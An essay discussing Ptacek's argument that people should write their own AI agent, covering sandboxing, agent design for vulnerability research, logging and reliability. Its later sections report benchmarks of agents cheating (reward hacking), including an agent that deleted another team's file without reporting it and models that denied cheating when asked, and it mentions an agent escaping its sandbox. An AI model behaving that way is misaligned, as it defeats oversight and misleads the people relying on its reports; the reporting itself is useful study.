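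The other option is to keep bash and put it in a sandbox. In mini-SWE-agent, this means replacing `subprocess.run` with a command that runs inside a container, an isolated environment on the same machine. The container protects the user's other files, but the agent can still send secrets stored inside it over the network. One sandbox that Willison described in November 2026 therefore lets the agent contact only hosts on a list. Passwords are added to outgoing requests outside the sandbox, so the agent never holds them. Even professionals can get sandboxing wrong. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent broke out of its sandbox and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Willison, 2026, *257 posts tagged “coding-agents”*).

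So a beginner can add bash in ten minutes, as Ptacek says, but should first spend some time deciding where it will run.

### Which steps to code

Ptacek doesn't claim to have solved agent design. His post lists four open problems:

- how much to leave to the model's unpredictable choices and how much to fix in code;
- how to check an agent's work against facts, so that it can't stop early on a false report of success;
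- how to connect agents that work in stages, and in what form to pass results between them;
- how to allocate tokens and contain costs.

Ptacek's example is a program that looks for security flaws in other software. The programmer could write a loop that gives the model every file in turn, or let the model choose which files to read. One agent could look for many kinds of flaw at once, or the program could run a separate agent for each kind. The program could start from the raw code or from an index of its functions. Ptacek left these choices open in 2025.

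By March 2026, Ptacek had an answer from Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Anthropic who had been a guest on Security Cryptography Whatever (2026), a podcast that Ptacek co-hosted. *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* describes Carlini's short script, which starts one run of Claude Code for each source file in a project. Each run begins at its own file but can follow the code into other files, and it writes a report on any flaw it finds. The script then gives each report to a new run to verify that the flaw is real.

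Very little of this is fixed in code. The loop over files starts the search from every part of the project and gives the model many attempts, each from a slightly different place. The model decides where to go from there and what counts as suspicious. The stages communicate through plain written reports. The new run that checks a report doesn't start with the reasoning that produced it, but unless it tests the flaw, it is still a model checking a model's work and not a check against facts.

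That second run seems necessary. In an independent trial, *Can you just vibe vulnerabilities*, Claude reported an image program's ability to overwrite a file as a flaw, though this was a normal feature.

Ptacek reports that Carlini's team used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 500 validated, high-severity flaws. He puts the success rate of the two-stage process at "almost 100%" but doesn't say how anyone measured it. The process found a serious flaw in how Ghost, a popular system for publishing websites, handled its database. One reader on Hacker News complained that the post contained "very little actual data". About a month later Ptacek, who posts there as tptacek, responded to similar doubts by saying that he and many other researchers had reproduced the results.

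The result supports his view that a simple design can achieve a lot, but Carlini wrote the script around Claude Code rather than a harness of his own. The success therefore shows how little code was needed on top of a commercial agent.

It also went against what Ptacek had expected. He admits he started out imagining the specialised tools a security agent could use, such as code indexers and fuzzers (programs that feed software random input until it breaks), but Carlini used none of them. Ptacek connects this with "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay in which the AI researcher Richard Sutton argued that more data and computing power beat methods built on human expertise.

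An old friend of Ptacek's at a large software vendor disagreed. The friend expected layers of defence to keep attacks difficult even once flaws are easy to find, and thought people who could combine agents with program analysis would still have the advantage. Ptacek wrote that he would be happy to be a little wrong about this, because those tools are the exciting part of the work.

Some evidence supports the friend. *On the money* describes Slice, a tool that uses conventional program analysis to choose which code the model reads. Slice rediscovered a known flaw in the Linux kernel for about $3 a run. Finding a known flaw is easier than finding a new one, but at that price a coded step that narrows the search may be worthwhile even when the model could do the task without it.

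## What writing an agent teaches and what it leaves hidden

Ptacek ends *You Should Write An Agent* by doubting that "anybody starts to understand this technology until they've built something with it". He never sets the argument out step by step, but it seems to need three premises:

1. To judge agents well, a person has to know how they work.
2. Reading about agents, or using ones that other people wrote, does not give that knowledge.
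3. Writing a small agent does.

If all three claims are true, anyone who wants to be right about agents should write one. Hacker News readers disputed each of them.

### Who needs to know how agents work

One reader said that people don't need to build a piece of software to understand what that kind of software can do. This is true for many questions. Someone choosing an agent to fix bugs can look at benchmark scores, and someone who wonders whether an agent saves time can use one for a week.

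Other questions are harder to answer from outside, but someone who knows the loop can at least work out where to look. If an agent stops following an instruction after two hours, they can check whether the instruction is still in the context. If they want to know whether it could email customer data to a stranger, they can check whether any of its tools can send email. If a company says its agent "remembers" people, they can check what text the program saves and puts back into the context later. Questions like these come up constantly in security, so Ptacek may be generalising a little from his own job.

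### Reading, using and writing

The discussion contains evidence that reading can be enough. One reader learned from the post that the chat program sends the whole context every time, which is the central fact about how it works. Apparently amazed, this reader wrote the fact in capitals and immediately began to consider a better design. Another had learned it by using Cline, a ready-made coding agent. Cline ran out of room for the conversation and summarised it, which broke the illusion of a continuous exchange. However, this reader added that the point is easy to miss for anyone who never pushes a model hard or builds an agent.

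A third reader had colleagues with a very complicated idea of how products like Cursor work. That supports Ptacek, but the reader planned to explain it better next time with help from the post, rather than make them write code.

So Ptacek's closing sentence is too strong. It is more plausible that writing a program exposes gaps in understanding that a reader can miss, because the program goes wrong. If the code never adds the model's replies to the list, for example, the answers to follow-up questions stop making sense, and the programmer has to find out why. This only helps people who work through the code, since pasting in Ptacek's version and watching it run teaches little more than reading it does.

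Another reader would skip the exercise, connect a tool like `ping` to Claude through an MCP server, and ask Claude the same question about Google. Ptacek agreed that Claude Code can do everything his toy does and much more. But he said this teaches less, saves little time, and ties the programmer to Claude Code's way of arranging the context, which is one of very many. His last reason is the best one, because somebody who has only used Claude Code could easily assume that all agents have to work the same way. Writing the Alph and Ralph program, with its two lists and a coin toss, makes it obvious that somebody chose Claude Code's design.

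One reader objected that they didn't have time for everything worth doing, and could equally well be building a processor out of logic gates. Ptacek estimates that a first agent takes 30 to 45 minutes, which is believable for about fifty lines of code.

Ptacek also argues that spending those minutes building an agent makes critics more credible, because they no longer sound like people who don't know how agents work. The discussion offers some support. A reader who finds LLMs "a bit overblown" still called writing a few agents incredibly informative. Another had built agents and still described them as a solution looking for a problem.

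All of this evidence comes from people who chose to comment, and those who learned nothing had less reason to. It also doesn't show that builders judge agents better than careful readers do. A fair test would be to give two groups an hour, one to read the post and the other to write the program, and then ask both to predict what an unfamiliar agent will do.

### Riding a bicycle and explaining one

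One reader replied to Ptacek's bicycle comparison that most people who can ride don't know how they steer. To turn left, a cyclist first nudges the handlebars to the right, which makes the bicycle lean left, and then steers into the lean. Riders do this without thinking, and the reader bet that most would describe it wrongly.

The objection rests on the difference between a skill and an explanation. Learning to ride a bicycle gives a person a skill, which is hard to put into words and therefore hard to learn from a book. What people get from writing an agent is mostly an explanation, since the loop fits into ten lines of plain English and anyone who has written it can say what each line does. That makes the loop more like boiling water, Ptacek's example of a concept that is easy to grasp without trying it. Another reader suggested a better analogy, in which a blacksmith who has to make his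 own tools ends up with a hammer but benefits more from learning what makes a hammer strong.

The model is the part of an agent that does resemble a bicycle. People learn through use how much to ask of it at once and when it is likely to give up, and they can learn this in any harness, including one they bought. In *The Bicycle Needs Riding to be Understood*, Dubach endorses Ptacek's analogy from his experience building agents. However, his main example of what surprised him is a fact about models, whose effort increases as a task gets more complex and then "inexplicably" declines. Dubach had noticed this, but building agents had not explained it to him.

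What people learn from writing an agent also depends on what they build. One reader who built a coding agent reported learning an immense amount about terminal emulators, Unicode and the codes that control text on a screen, none of which are specific to AI.

### What the program can control

The exercise does make two important things plain: the model keeps nothing between calls, and it can only request a ping, not run one. What happens to a request is up to the program. Ptacek's extra line logged each one, and a few more lines would let the program refuse some of them:

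```
for each tool call in the reply:
    write the tool's name and arguments to the log
    if the host is on the approved list:
        result = the output of ping
    otherwise:
        result = "refused: this host is not on the list"
    add the call and the result to the context
```

After a refusal, the model may output a call to another host or a message that it couldn't finish. A counter in the loop would stop the agent after, say, twenty calls, even if the model's next output was another call. Someone who has written this code is unlikely to think of an agent as something that acts freely on a computer by itself.

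However, the control works only as well as the rule it enforces. A program can easily check a host against a list, but with bash, one approved command may start a script that does a hundred things, none of which comes back through the loop for approval.

### Why did it do that?

The log also leaves out the reason for each request. Ptacek's log shows which three addresses the model chose, but not why. One reader objected more generally that people struggle to form an intuition about LLMs because the models are unpredictable and their inner workings are opaque, and that building an agent changes neither.

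Another reader blamed the opacity on cloud services and advised people to write an agent around a model on their own computer. This exposes the formatting that OpenAI's API hides, but the model is still billions of numbers, and having them on a laptop doesn't show why it picked 8.8.8.8.

Khare, who writes about monitoring agents, points out that in ordinary software a programmer can trace a decision to a particular piece of code. In an agent, the decision happens inside the model, but the program can still record the context, prompt and available tools that went into it.

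Such a record makes experiments possible. A programmer could take the context from just before the first ping, change the tool's description from "ping some host on the internet" to "ping one host", and run it twenty times with each wording. If the model pings three hosts with the first wording and one with the second, the wording probably caused the difference. This is easier in a home-made agent than in a product that doesn't give the programmer access to the context.

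Records can also explain ordinary problems. The team in *Building an internal agent* had to add logging because colleagues reported a bug whenever the agent did something odd. The cause was often an ambiguous prompt that led the model to use its tools badly. The author found this reassuring, but the colleagues just wanted the tools to work.

### A first success proves little

"Everybody loves building agents, nobody likes debugging them," another reader wrote. The first few tasks go so well that the programmer gets excited and moves on to harder ones. Then one run fails at step 17, the next at step 41 and another at step 9, and the programmer can't reproduce any of the failures.

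Arithmetic explains much of this. If each step goes wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, then a run of *n* steps succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 2%, a run of three steps succeeds 94% of the time and one of 41 steps only 44%. The longer run fails more often because it has more steps, even though the agent is no worse at step 41 than at step 1.

An agent's steps are not independent in practice. A model can recover from an error, but the failed attempt stays in the context and can cause more errors later. Ronacher found that failures need "strict isolation" or they disrupt the loop.

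A handful of good runs is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. An agent that fails 63% of the time will still succeed three times in a row about once in twenty tries. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%, a programmer needs 59 runs without a failure. Few people who set aside 45 minutes will do that by hand, but they can leave the program to run 59 times overnight. Experienced builders in the discussion recommended testing each change with hundreds of parallel runs, then rerunning old cases to make sure none has broken.

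Somebody still has to decide whether each run was clean. *You can't debug what you can't see* (2026), from CNCF, a foundation that supports open-source software, draws on months of running agents. It reports that the hardest part was understanding what agents do when they go wrong, not building them. Agents rarely crash with a helpful error message. Instead, they repeat themselves, use up tokens, or produce plausible output that is slightly wrong.

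At Fly.io, around 2021, Ptacek set up a small fleet of probes to check the company's network, and found it tedious to turn their data into something usable. Later he gave an agent `ping`, `dig` and `traceroute`, and it did a reasonable job with far less work. He says it is much easier to get an agent past "the 90% threshold of utility" than to build a good monitoring system. But he says Fly.io wasn't using agents for this at the time, and he doesn't claim they would beat a good conventional system.

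Ptacek warns that people who have only read about agents wrongly think they understand them. This is also a risk for his own argument, because someone who has seen an agent give one impressive answer about Google may make the same mistake with more confidence.

### Same loop, different model

In Ptacek's program, the model's name is a single string. A programmer can replace "gpt-5" with the name of another OpenAI model without changing the loop, but the agent may behave quite differently.

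The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. This cheating, also known as reward hacking, means taking a shortcut that looks like success, or doing something the agent shouldn't, instead of doing the job properly. The test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, and Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

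In one example, an agent had to free up space in a cache of files that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. A log in a homemade agent would have recorded the deletion, but the entry would have looked like the entry for any other deletion. The program could have refused the deletion only if the programmer had thought beforehand to make it check which files were in use.

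The models may not explain the whole range. OpenAI notes in its advice on outside testing that a harness can change how a system uses tools and recovers from mistakes. If Gray Swan ran some models in different harnesses from others, that could explain part of the range. The models probably account for most of it, though. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, so the company whose model did worst can also produce one with a low rate. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the institute concluded that cheating depends substantially on how developers train a model, not just on how capable it is.

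That institute, the AI Security Institute (AISI), studied cheating in its cybersecurity tests, which it defined as any action that went outside the scope of the task or broke an explicit rule. A second LLM read the record of each run to find such actions. It may have missed some, so the results are minimum estimates. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model tried to cheat at least sometimes, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When questioned afterwards, models often failed to admit it, so a programmer can't find out whether an agent cheated just by asking it.

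Telling a model not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 security tasks under three sets of instructions and checked all 1,518 runs individually. With no instruction about cheating, 37.1% of the apparent successes involved it. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Even so, eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the instructions made four models cheat more often.

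Anyone who has written the loop has some idea why this might happen. An instruction is more text in the context, which the model may not follow, while a rule in the code applies whatever the model produces. If a task shouldn't involve searching the web, the programmer can run the tools without internet access. But Kouremetis also found that, under stricter instructions, cheating moved from web searches towards probing the test system, so blocking internet access alone may not be enough.

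How soon a builder would notice any of this depends on the model. At Gray Swan's rates, someone running the same scenarios would see a case of cheating within two runs, on average, with Gemini 3.8 Flash, but would need about 125 runs with GPT-6.2 Astra and would have to check each one.
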